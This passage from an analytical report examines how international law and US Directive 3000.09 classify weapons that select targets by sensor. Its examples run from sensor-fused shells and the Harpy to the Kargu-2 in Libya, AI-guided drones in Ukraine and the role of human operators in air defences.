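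On balance, governments left the question of control undecided. Their choice still affects later talks, because a government that keeps BONUS or SMArt 155 cannot easily argue that every weapon that selects targets by sensor is unacceptable. To be consistent, it would have to explain which limits on place, time and target make its own shells acceptable, and the 2008 treaty does not specify those limits.

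### Withdrawal and new production since 2025

Lithuania left the treaty on 6 March 2025. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, no state had previously withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least 47 countries condemned the decision. Members may own BONUS and SMArt 155, so Lithuania did not have to leave to buy them. Its withdrawal matters for the weapons that the treaty bans, including the Sensor Fuzed Weapon and older types that scatter submunitions over an area.

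Vanuatu joined the treaty in September 2025, bringing its membership to 112. Most of the other changes have been outside the treaty. The Cluster Munition Coalition lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users, and found new production in nine countries, including China, Israel, Poland and South Korea. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions for the United States. According to Handicap International's German summary of the coalition's findings (2026), the US State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned transfer of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

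These events weaken the ban, but they are poor evidence of governments' views on target selection by sensor, because armies also want cluster munitions that have no target sensors. Members held a review conference in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) reported a Cambodian official's statement that the conference had condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. That condemnation does not cover the BONUS and SMArt 155 shells that Ukraine has fired, because the treaty's definition of cluster munitions excludes them.

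## Semi-autonomous weapons in United States policy

The cluster munitions treaty determines which sensor-fused weapons its members may own, but not how much of the targeting a person must do. The US Department of Defense has had written rules on this since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It replaced the directive in January 2023 with a revised edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds only American forces, but the United States presented it to the 2014 CCW meeting as a model for other governments.

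### Three classes and one standard

| Class | What defines it | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | After activation, it can select and strike targets with no further action by an operator | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The same, but its design lets an operator step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable | No, if it defends bases, vehicles or ships by striking objects, within set conditions; otherwise yes |
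| Semi-autonomous | Its users intend it to strike only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected | No |

The definitions overlap because autonomous weapons are defined by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend. A homing missile may be able to pick one ship out of several without help, even when the captain who fires it intends it for a particular ship. The Pentagon treats such a missile as semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz proposed defining autonomous weapons by intention too, as weapons meant to strike targets that no person has specifically decided on, but the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive kept the word "can" in its definition.

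The directive requires weapons of every class to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It attaches some testable conditions to this phrase. The weapon must work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls. The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get instructions before continuing. The 2012 edition limited only the time.

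The directive's requirement for human judgement is mainly a standard for designers. The weapon has to allow that judgement, but nobody has to approve or watch each strike. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that some readers wrongly take the directive to require a human in or on the loop throughout an attack.

### The senior review

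An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

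Many people misread this procedure. Gubrud (2015), a critic of the policy, writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that commentators widely took it for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon denied that it was one. According to the legal website Lawfare, some department leaders also treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing such weapons.

The public does not know how often officials have used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons.

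Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, but they still need realistic testing and a legal review, and they must meet the same standard of human judgement. Gubrud's view that the exemption gives them a "green light" for immediate development is therefore somewhat overstated. However, ordinary procurement officials can approve them, and the department does not have to publish its record that a weapon is exempt. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore determines the seniority of the officials who must consider its risks.

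DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 edition still appeared to be the latest public version in early December.

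### Missiles that find their target after launch

The semi-autonomous class includes weapons that home in on a target an operator has chosen, among them many drones with automatic final guidance. It also includes missiles that detect their target only after launch, because the target is beyond the seeker's range when the operator fires.

Scharre and Horowitz trace the method to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The torpedo could not tell one ship from another, but submarine crews fired it only after they had found an enemy ship and aimed at it. The microphones then corrected the aim.

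The directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the targets the operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how crews use the weapon as well as how engineers built it. The directive sets no minimum for this probability. Suppose a seeker covers 100 square kilometres of sea when it switches on, and other ships are scattered at random. If there is one for every 1,000 square kilometres, the chance that at least one is in view is about 10 per cent. In a strait with one for every 100 square kilometres, it is about 63 per cent. A crew in the strait could maximise the probability by choosing the best available direction and moment, and still have a poor chance that only the selected targets are in view.

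### Brimstone and the kill box

The Brimstone missile's two modes, laser guidance and the kill-box search, are a good test of the American directive's definitions, although Britain does not have to apply the directive.

In the laser mode, the directive would probably not apply, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives laser guidance as an example. In the kill-box mode, the result depends on why the officer drew the box. If a drone has just filmed a column of twelve armoured vehicles and the officer draws the box around it, the officer has selected a specific target group and the missile is semi-autonomous. If the officer draws the same box because enemy armour often uses that road, there is no specific target group. The 2012 edition did not define the term, so a lawyer might have argued that "enemy tanks on this road" was such a group. In 2023 the Department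 of Defense added a definition that rules out most of that argument. The group must now be a discrete one, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and a general class or a particular model of tank does not qualify.

The same missile, with the same software and the same box, can therefore belong to either class. An American commander who wanted to use it against any armour that appeared would need the senior officials' approval, unless they had already approved that use. The directive also forbids commanders to use a weapon as an autonomous one without such approval if it was approved as semi-autonomous. This is a real restriction on use, but outsiders cannot check whether commanders observe it.

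Amoroso and Tamburrini take a similar view of the kill box, holding that an officer who expects armour but has not identified any has not selected a target. But they would make no exception for such an attack, whereas American policy allows it if senior officials approve the weapon for that use.

### LRASM and the ship among others

The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is an American missile that was entering production in 2015. Gubrud describes a video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, in which the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack among others nearby and plans its final approach, all without contact with a human decision maker. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics event whether the missile was an autonomous weapon. They did not answer, but the New York Times reporter John Markoff later got confirmation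 that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

The part of the definition on homing after launch assumes that procedures keep other ships out of the seeker's view. LRASM does not closely fit this part, because the video presents the missile as meant to cope when other ships are in view. The Pentagon's classification makes more sense under another part, which lets a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify possible targets by itself as long as an operator has decided which target to strike. Scharre and Horowitz likewise consider a weapon semi-autonomous if it uses target recognition only to make sure of hitting the target a person chose.

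The older Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile shows how much this depends on what the weapon can recognise. The US Navy introduced it in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. It also flew towards an enemy ship that the launching crew had located, and if it found nothing on arrival, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour. CNAS counts the missile as autonomous, although the crew had a particular ship in mind, and describes the autonomous weapons of that period as recognising only classes of target, such as ships.

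If LRASM can reliably tell the chosen cruiser from every other vessel in such an area, it carries out a person's decision. If it can only recognise "a large warship", it may hit a different one, perhaps from a neutral navy, that the operator did not select. Neither the maker's video nor the label "semi-autonomous" can show how reliably the missile makes this distinction.

### The sensor-fused munition

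Under the directive, a sensor-fused bomb dropped on a known group of tanks is semi-autonomous. The 2012 edition listed "sub-munitions" among the things that could be semi-autonomous. CNAS acknowledges that each warhead selects its own vehicle, and explains that the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous because a person selected the group.

CNAS supports this by citing part of a sentence in the 2012 directive, which forbids semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and striking targets or groups that no operator had selected. The full sentence applies only to weapons on uncrewed platforms that have lost contact with their operators, so it does not cover a bomb dropped by a crewed aircraft. However, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to the same restriction. The Department of Defense removed the sentence about lost contact in 2023 but kept the more general duty to break off or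 ask for instructions.

Scharre and Horowitz give a practical reason for the classification. The warheads search so briefly that the weapon would be "useless" to a crew that did not know which group of vehicles it was attacking. They make the same point about two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile can fly 90 km at more than 1,200 km per hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and the user has to fire it at a radar that somebody has already found. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, which gives it time to search for a radar. Even if both weapons had equally simple sensors, only the Harpy's user could launch it without a particular radar in mind.

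This is a good account of how a sensible crew would use a sensor-fused weapon, but "useless" is too strong. A commander with plenty of shells may still fire BONUS into woods where tanks might be hiding. Investigators also found no damaged armour from the strikes in Yemen, which makes it hard to assume that users always know of a group of tanks.

For American forces, the 2023 definition covers this gap better than the argument about usefulness does. Six tanks beside a wood are a discrete group, but "any tanks in these four woods" is a type of target within a boundary, so an attack on them would not be semi-autonomous. BONUS, which the United States also holds, may fall outside the directive entirely. The directive does not apply to "unguided munitions", which it does not define, and neither the BONUS shell nor its submunitions steer towards a target. It would be odd if the bomb counted as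 semi-autonomous because it has a guidance kit, while a shell that selects vehicles in the same way was excluded because it has none.

The ICRC calls the same munitions autonomous because the sensor determines which vehicle each warhead hits. The two sides disagree about whether a human who chooses a group has chosen a target.

### The case for judgement before launch

American policy assumes that people can make the important judgements before they fire. They decide whether the tanks are enemy tanks, whether civilians are close by, which weapon suits the place and whether the attack is worth the risk. A person watching the last four seconds of a submunition's search would have no time to make further judgements.

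The amount of judgement a weapon must allow also depends on the weapon and the setting. In a 2016 statement, reported in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States said it had deliberately left the standard vague because the right level of human judgement changes with the environment.

Two older American weapons illustrate this reasoning, although both predate the directive. CAPTOR, which the Navy introduced in 1979, was a mine on the floor of the deep ocean that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine, without a person approving the attack. CNAS nevertheless rates the risk of a mistake as extremely low, because the mine did not respond to surface ships, no civilian objects were present at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that would have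 searched about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but defence leaders never put it into service because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high. A rule requiring the same human role in both cases would be too strict for CAPTOR or too lax for LOCAAS.

Defenders of the policy add that sensors have often given people more control over where weapons strike. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than a kilometre from their targets. CNAS also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan, which found that mistaken identification led to about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused. People made most of those mistakes, which is good evidence against assuming that human selection of targets is always safer. But it does not show that a heat sensor would have done better, especially since many of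 the targets in Afghanistan were people rather than armoured vehicles.

The argument for a flexible standard is sound, since the mine and the flying weapon need different treatment. But the Pentagon alone decides what is appropriate and does not reveal which weapons have passed, so outsiders cannot tell how low the standard can go.

### Gubrud's objection

Gubrud argues that weapons classed as semi-autonomous can in practice choose their own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may do everything an autonomous one does, including searching, identifying, prioritising and firing, except for the nominal act of selecting the target. The operator can make that selection before the search begins, sending the weapon on what Gubrud calls a "hunting mission". The 2012 directive did not specify whether an operator could select a target by name, type, location or behaviour, and Gubrud expected the answers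 to become more permissive as the technology improved.

The objection also concerns uncertainty about the target. A missile approaching a ship has only radar returns and infrared images, which change with the weather, the angle and the enemy's countermeasures. Its computer scores how well they match the expected target, and the missile attacks if the score is above some threshold. The threshold cannot require certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. So the operator may have selected a cruiser, but the missile's computer still has to determine whether the object in front of it is that cruiser. Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention, even if it does what its user intended, which only means "it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)".

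Scharre and Horowitz had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. If every homing weapon is autonomous, they wrote, then armies have had autonomous weapons for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". They see a large difference between a missile fired at a target a person chose and a weapon sent to find any target of a certain kind. They suggested calling the first "human-targeted" and the second "self-targeted". In the case of the six tanks, they would answer that the operator chose to destroy all six and the warheads only divided them up.

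Gubrud answers that "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future", and would not ban every weapon that fits the broad definition. A treaty could exempt some classes, restrict others and prohibit weapons that hunt, a group in which Gubrud includes LRASM and LOCAAS. This largely answers the objection that the definition would cover old torpedoes. It also brings the two positions closer together, because Gubrud would now need a way to distinguish a torpedo from a hunting weapon, and the obvious criteria are how widely a weapon searches and how much its user knows about the target.

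The objection about uncertainty is less decisive than it looks, since a soldier looking through binoculars can also mistake one ship for another. The objection about the meaning of selection is stronger. The Pentagon partly answered it in 2023 by ruling that an operator cannot select merely a type of target, a possibility that had worried Gubrud. It did not explain how much of the search for a properly selected group the weapon may do.

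### A group, an area or a type

The 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a target or group is to be attacked, and the 2023 edition changed this to "identification". By either definition, a commander who picks out six tanks has selected a specific group. A warhead that distinguishes one of those tanks from its surroundings and fires at it has also identified an individual target. The definitions therefore allow two selections in one attack, and the human selection determines whether the weapon is classed as semi-autonomous.

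That is reasonable as long as the group stays together and away from anything similar. A sensor can detect that an object is hot and shaped like a tank, but not that it was one of the six the drone crew saw. The warheads hit members of the selected group only because nothing else within reach fits the target profile. If a seventh tank were there, perhaps an abandoned one with a family sheltering beside it, the warheads would treat it the same way.

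In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may look for them one by one. At 30 km per hour, a tank could have travelled 10 km in 20 minutes, so the search could cover more than 300 square kilometres. The drones might find tanks from the original formation, tanks from another unit or civilian vehicles that resemble them. The commander selected a group at the start, but the order has in effect become "attack any tanks in this area".

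Selecting an area is not the same as selecting a target, although it can have the same result when somebody has just checked everything inside the area. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon does not count as semi-autonomous if its operator selects only a type of target. The directive does not address cases where the operator selects a type of target within a set boundary, or where a selected group has dispersed. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon settle in the current revision how tightly bounded a specific target group must be.

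## Loitering munitions and drones that finish the attack themselves

A commander has to foresee about a minute of events when firing a sensor-fused shell, but may have to foresee nine hours of them when launching the newest version of the radar-hunting Harpy.

### The Harpy and the problem of waiting

Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars, and has sold it to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. According to Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the user programs the Harpy before launch with a route to a loitering area and the radar frequency bands to search for. The Harpy circles there until it detects a matching signal, then dives at the source without further human approval. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. Radar crews often switch off to avoid attack, so the ability to wait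 gives the Harpy a large advantage over a missile that cannot loiter.

The Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), markets it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), and advertises on its website that users can launch it without knowing where the target is.

Older accounts give the Harpy about two and a half hours in the air. If it can instead search the same imaginary 10 km by 10 km box for nine hours, its area multiplied by time is about 12.7 million times that of a BONUS shell. This ratio exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the Harpy attacks radars, and the box may contain only a few of them but thousands of warm vehicles.

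The Harpy's narrow target profile gives little protection against changes in everything else the commander knew at launch.

| What the commander believes at launch | How it could become false within nine hours | Would the radar signal reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the enemy is using these frequency bands in the area | Friendly troops capture a radar, or a neutral warship arrives | Not if the signal is in the same bands |
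| No civilians are near the radars | A crew drives its radar into a village, or refugees stop beside it | No |
| Destroying a radar will protect an air raid | The raid ends early or commanders cancel it | No |
| The fighting will continue | A ceasefire begins | Only if the crew switches off |

Most of these changes affect proportionality and precautions more than distinction. The Harpy may correctly find an enemy radar and still kill a family beside it for no military gain. Suppose civilians have a 5 per cent chance of gathering next to a radar in any given hour. The chance that they do so at least once is about 37 per cent over nine hours, but less than 0.1 per cent in the minute before a shell lands.

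*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes Shelby Smith's suggestion that loitering munitions with set limits on their range may offer some control without human monitoring. Such limits help with the first two rows of the table if the area is desert, but they do nothing about a cancelled raid or a ceasefire. A time limit would help with all four rows. A commander who launches the Harpy ten minutes before a raid and has it destroy itself when the raid ends has far less to predict than one who leaves it circling until evening.

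A radio link could also let somebody call off the attack. Bode and Watts report that the Harpy's developers added a data link in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets remotely. But Bode and Watts could not verify when armies have a person choose the target and when the weapon selects it automatically.

The Harop, a later IAI weapon, has a camera as well as a radar seeker. According to IAI, an operator directs it to the target area, picks the target on video and can abort the dive. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian air defences in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. It reportedly converted old biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards the Armenian lines as bait. When the radars came on to track the biplanes, the Harops attacked the radars. The bait also let the attackers choose roughly when the radars would come on.

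A camera on a loitering munition does not prove that a person uses it. IAI sells a smaller munition of this type, with a camera and a radar seeker, that can operate under human control or fully autonomously. An observer who saw it strike could not tell which mode the user had chosen.

### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The same difficulty affects the best-known report of an autonomous attack on people. In spring 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove Khalifa Haftar's forces back from around Tripoli. A UN Panel of Experts described the offensive in a March 2021 report. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the relevant paragraphs.

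The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor Turkish drone that dives into its target. The panel added that the autonomous systems' programming let them attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

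These sentences do not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target in Libya. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy, and "remotely engaged" could mean that an operator controlled the attack from a screen. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have one, and even a drone attacking without a link might have been finishing an attack on a truck that its operator had picked, although the word "find" suggests that the panel meant more than this.

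The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", which James Vincent, in an article for The Verge that Rešlová also reprints, took to mean Haftar's troops. But in the report, the phrase directly follows a reference to Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and most naturally describes their loss. Government forces were also firing howitzers and rockets in the offensive, which makes it harder to attribute any death to one weapon. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed people.

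The manufacturer, STM, has given two accounts of what the drone can do. Before the UN report, it advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and a 2018 promotional video showed the drone detecting and striking a parked pick-up truck. In June 2021, its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Bode and Watts think STM most probably changed its language rather than the technology. This is plausible, but neither account is strong evidence, because the company had a commercial reason to boast in 2018 and a reputation to protect in 2021. The drone could probably attack on its own, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

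The Kargu-2 can fly for only half an hour and has a range of 10 km, so its user has much less to foresee than a Harpy's user does. But its target profile is potentially much worse because its software, according to STM, can respond to vehicles and people. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted by The Verge, points out that a child walking down a street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but that image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. The Kargu-2's short flight time does not make up for this risk on a crowded street.

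### Three kinds of automatic guidance in Ukraine

News reports from Ukraine often use "AI drone" for weapons that leave quite different decisions to people. The table separates three kinds of guidance, although one drone may be capable of all three.

| What the software does | What a person has chosen | Last moment a person can intervene | Published hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays locked on a target | The particular object | While the radio link works; otherwise, when locking on | About 80 per cent, for AI-assisted drones in general |
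| Finds the target again after losing the signal | The particular object, before the software lost it | When the signal fails | None that is separate |
| Chooses among candidates | At most a type of target, an area and a time | Launch, or the loss of the link if somebody is watching | None |

In a lock-on, the pilot sees a truck through the drone's camera and marks it, and software steers the drone into it. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes a version in which the software finds possible targets and the operator confirms which are real. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) describes footage from April 2026 in which a red square marks a Russian truck before a Ukrainian Hornet hits it. The Hornet is an American-made drone with a wingspan of about two metres. It costs $6,000 and can strike at 200 km per hour.

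The most useful published figure comes from Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal. AI raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. That reduces the number of drones needed for each hit from two or three to about 1.25. The figure does not separate locking onto a chosen target from other uses of AI. It also does not measure whether the target was lawful, since a drone that hits the wrong truck still counts as accurate.

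Okunev reports in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* that, according to commanders, the Hornet made successful strikes up to ten times as frequent in some areas. This figure measures the number of successful strikes, not the share of launches that succeed, so crews could achieve the same increase by launching ten times as many drones at the same accuracy.

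Lock-on is the easiest of the three to reconcile with human control, and the ICRC does not count it as autonomy under its definition. But the person must have seen enough to make a choice. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Мартищенко's report for the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, one speaker praises software that puts a square on a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who confirms that square is trusting the software's identification. At 200 km per hour, the drone covers the kilometre in 18 seconds, which may be long enough to notice a bus if the picture is clear and the link still works.

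#### After the signal is lost

Ukraine said the drones that struck Russian military aircraft in June 2025 used AI to find and hit their targets when they lost signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The defence newsletter Trench Art reports that the Hornet can also steer itself into its target after the operator loses contact. Neither source gives a success rate for those attacks.

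If the camera keeps the target in view, losing the radio link changes little except that nobody can call off the attack. The case is harder if the drone also loses sight of the target and has to find it again. Bombers parked at an air base are still there 20 seconds later, and probably nothing else nearby looks like them. A truck at 60 km per hour can move more than 300 metres in that time and pass several others. If the software accepts any truck that resembles the last image, the drone may strike one that the pilot never saw.

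Whether that counts as carrying out the pilot's decision depends on how the software recognises the target and on what else is on the road. In a column of army trucks, switching from one to the next may make no legal difference, much as it does not matter which of six enemy tanks a sensor-fused warhead hits. The switch matters a great deal on a road with civilian traffic. A designer could make the drone abandon the attack if the vehicle it sees does not match the original closely enough, but this would waste more drones.

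#### Software that chooses

LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports the most serious case. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. LB.ua writes that analysis of the debris showed the drone had used an AI system to choose its target by itself.

If this finding is right, it is much closer to a documented wrong selection than anything investigators found among the sensor-fused strikes in Yemen. But LB.ua gives it in one sentence of an introduction, without naming the analysts or describing their evidence. Wreckage can show that a drone carried software able to choose a target, but investigators would probably need a surviving flight record to show that the software did so. It is also unclear whether the software mistook the petrol station for something else or whether somebody had told it to look for petrol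 stations, in which case a person chose the type of target and the software only found an example. Either way, the person who launched the drone over a city bears responsibility for what it might find there.

Ukrainian forces also have drones that may be able to choose their own targets. According to LB.ua, the Bumblebee uses AI to pick out a particular kind of target from a database and can operate with or without a pilot. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the Hornet's optical system as being for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". A defence source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or roughly 110 a day. This shows how common drones with this capability have become, but not how many attacked without a person choosing the target.

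Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian developer, places the first such attacks earlier. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* (June 2026) reports his claim that drones worked entirely without operators in tests near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years before, during the Ukrainian counteroffensive. That counteroffensive was in 2023, so either the date or the setting is slightly off. The account also comes from someone who builds these systems.

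On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance does not imply autonomous target selection, because a drone that navigates to a fixed address without satellite signals has not selected the address.

In most accounts, people still make the main decisions. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be on it within a few years. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls human oversight of decisions to strike "critical". These judgements about the war as a whole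 do not rule out that some drones already choose their own targets.

### How jamming moves the decision

Armies have a practical reason to let drones carry out more of the attack themselves. A pilot needs a radio link to receive video and send commands. Enemy jammers drown out that link with noise, and they are often close to the vehicles they protect, so the pilot tends to lose the drone in the last part of its flight. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Stepanenko (2025) reported in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that by June 2025 Russia and Ukraine were both developing AI to get around jamming and depend less on operators.

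If a jammer blocks the link within one kilometre of a truck, the pilot can pick out the truck from just outside that distance, and the software flies the remaining 18 seconds alone. If a stronger jammer reaches five kilometres, the drone has to fly alone for 90 seconds, and it may be too far away for the pilot to recognise any vehicle before the link fails. In that case, software that can only hold a lock is useless, because the pilot hasn't chosen a target. The attacker can give up the attack, find another way to keep contact, or let the drone look for a target itself.

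Jamming gives armies a strong incentive to let drones finish attacks themselves, but does not make this inevitable. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, although the cable limits their range. An army can also restrict a drone's search to areas where the army has recently found only enemy vehicles. But each of these measures reduces range, takes time or misses targets, and commanders under pressure will be tempted to skip them.

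In January 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation and now its defence minister, called loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian officer, said at about the same time that Ukraine had not yet taken that step.

### Bode and Watts on a gradual loss of control

Bode and Watts's study catalogues 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. Most manufacturers said that a person inspects and approves each target, and often that someone can abort the strike. But Bode and Watts also found that many of the weapons seemed to have a latent ability to identify, track and strike targets without this approval. An official of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

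They draw three concerns from this and from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The first is that it has become less certain when and where force will be used, and how people control particular strikes. The second is that armies use these weapons against people and in towns. The third is that governments pay too little attention to possible indiscriminate effects over a wide area. An operator near the front may also have too little time to question the software's suggestions, and may trust them too readily.

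Their evidence is stronger on what the weapons can do and how companies describe them than on what operators do in battle, which they could rarely observe. Their conclusion that control has already declined is therefore plausible but not proven. They also sometimes treat a weapon's maximum range as the area in which anything could become a target. The Warmate, a Polish loitering munition, can fly 30 km, but if its operator looks at one truck on video and approves the strike, its sensor does not endanger anything else in that range. A munition that circles with a camera before attacking can even give its operator more information than an artillery commander has. The risk to control arises when the link to the operator fails or the operator stops looking carefully.

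Bode and Watts want a treaty that requires a human to assess each target directly and in real time, limits the area and duration of use, and keeps autonomous versions out of populated areas. They would also prohibit machine learning for selecting and tracking targets. This prohibition might forbid software trained on images to keep tracking a truck that a pilot chose, even though the pilot made the important decision. A narrower rule could allow such software to track the chosen target but not to switch to another.

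### Roff on systems made of parts

Even a strict rule for each drone could miss a system in which no single part both selects and attacks targets. At an ICRC expert meeting in March 2016, Heather Roff argued that the first autonomous weapons would more probably be combinations of existing platforms than a single new machine. In her summary in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a commander chooses the area of battle, and the linked systems select targets within it. The commander cannot know which targets they will destroy. Together the platforms function as an autonomous weapon, even though none of them may be one on its own. The degree to which they do so depends on the number of platforms, the area they cover and how long they can keep operating, including by launching further munitions.

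An unarmed drone could scan a valley and mark every vehicle that resembles an army truck. A network could then send each mark to the nearest crew and, if the crew approves, its attack drone locks on to the vehicle and steers itself into it. Because the attack drone strikes only what a crew has approved, it might fit the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A person has selected the target if the crew studies each vehicle and rejects doubtful ones. But if a new mark arrives every 20 seconds and the crew approves them all, the software in the unarmed drone has in effect selected the targets, and people have really chosen only which valley to search.

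Ukraine already has much of the necessary network. Its Delta system shows soldiers the battlefield on a phone or tablet. *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (Легалов and Барышников, 2026) reports that the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that Delta joins every drone, sensor and strike platform together. That does not mean Delta selects targets, and a shared picture can help a crew notice that a truck marked as a target is an ambulance. To find out who chose a target, an investigator would have to trace the mark back to the last person who looked at the vehicle and could have rejected it as a target.

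## Air defences: when a supervising human does not have control

Air-defence operators sit at screens throughout an attack and can stop the weapon, so it is easy to name the person who could have rejected a target. This does not prove that the person had control. In 2003, American Patriot missiles killed three airmen in friendly aircraft while operators were supervising. Yet many people treat an operator's ability to intervene as proof of control. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes a 2020 paper by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The 2020 paper held that two air-defence systems seemed to be under meaningful human control, partly because a person could override them.

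### From radar contact to launch

A close-in weapon is the last defence of a ship or base. Its radar detects an approaching object, and a computer works out the object's speed and course and compares them with criteria people have set. A gun or short-range missile then fires. These weapons reach about 15 km, a distance a missile flying at 900 m per second covers in 17 seconds. In automatic mode, several of them, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly need only about six seconds from detection to firing. To prevent a wrong shot, an operator has to notice the mistake, understand it and act within that time.

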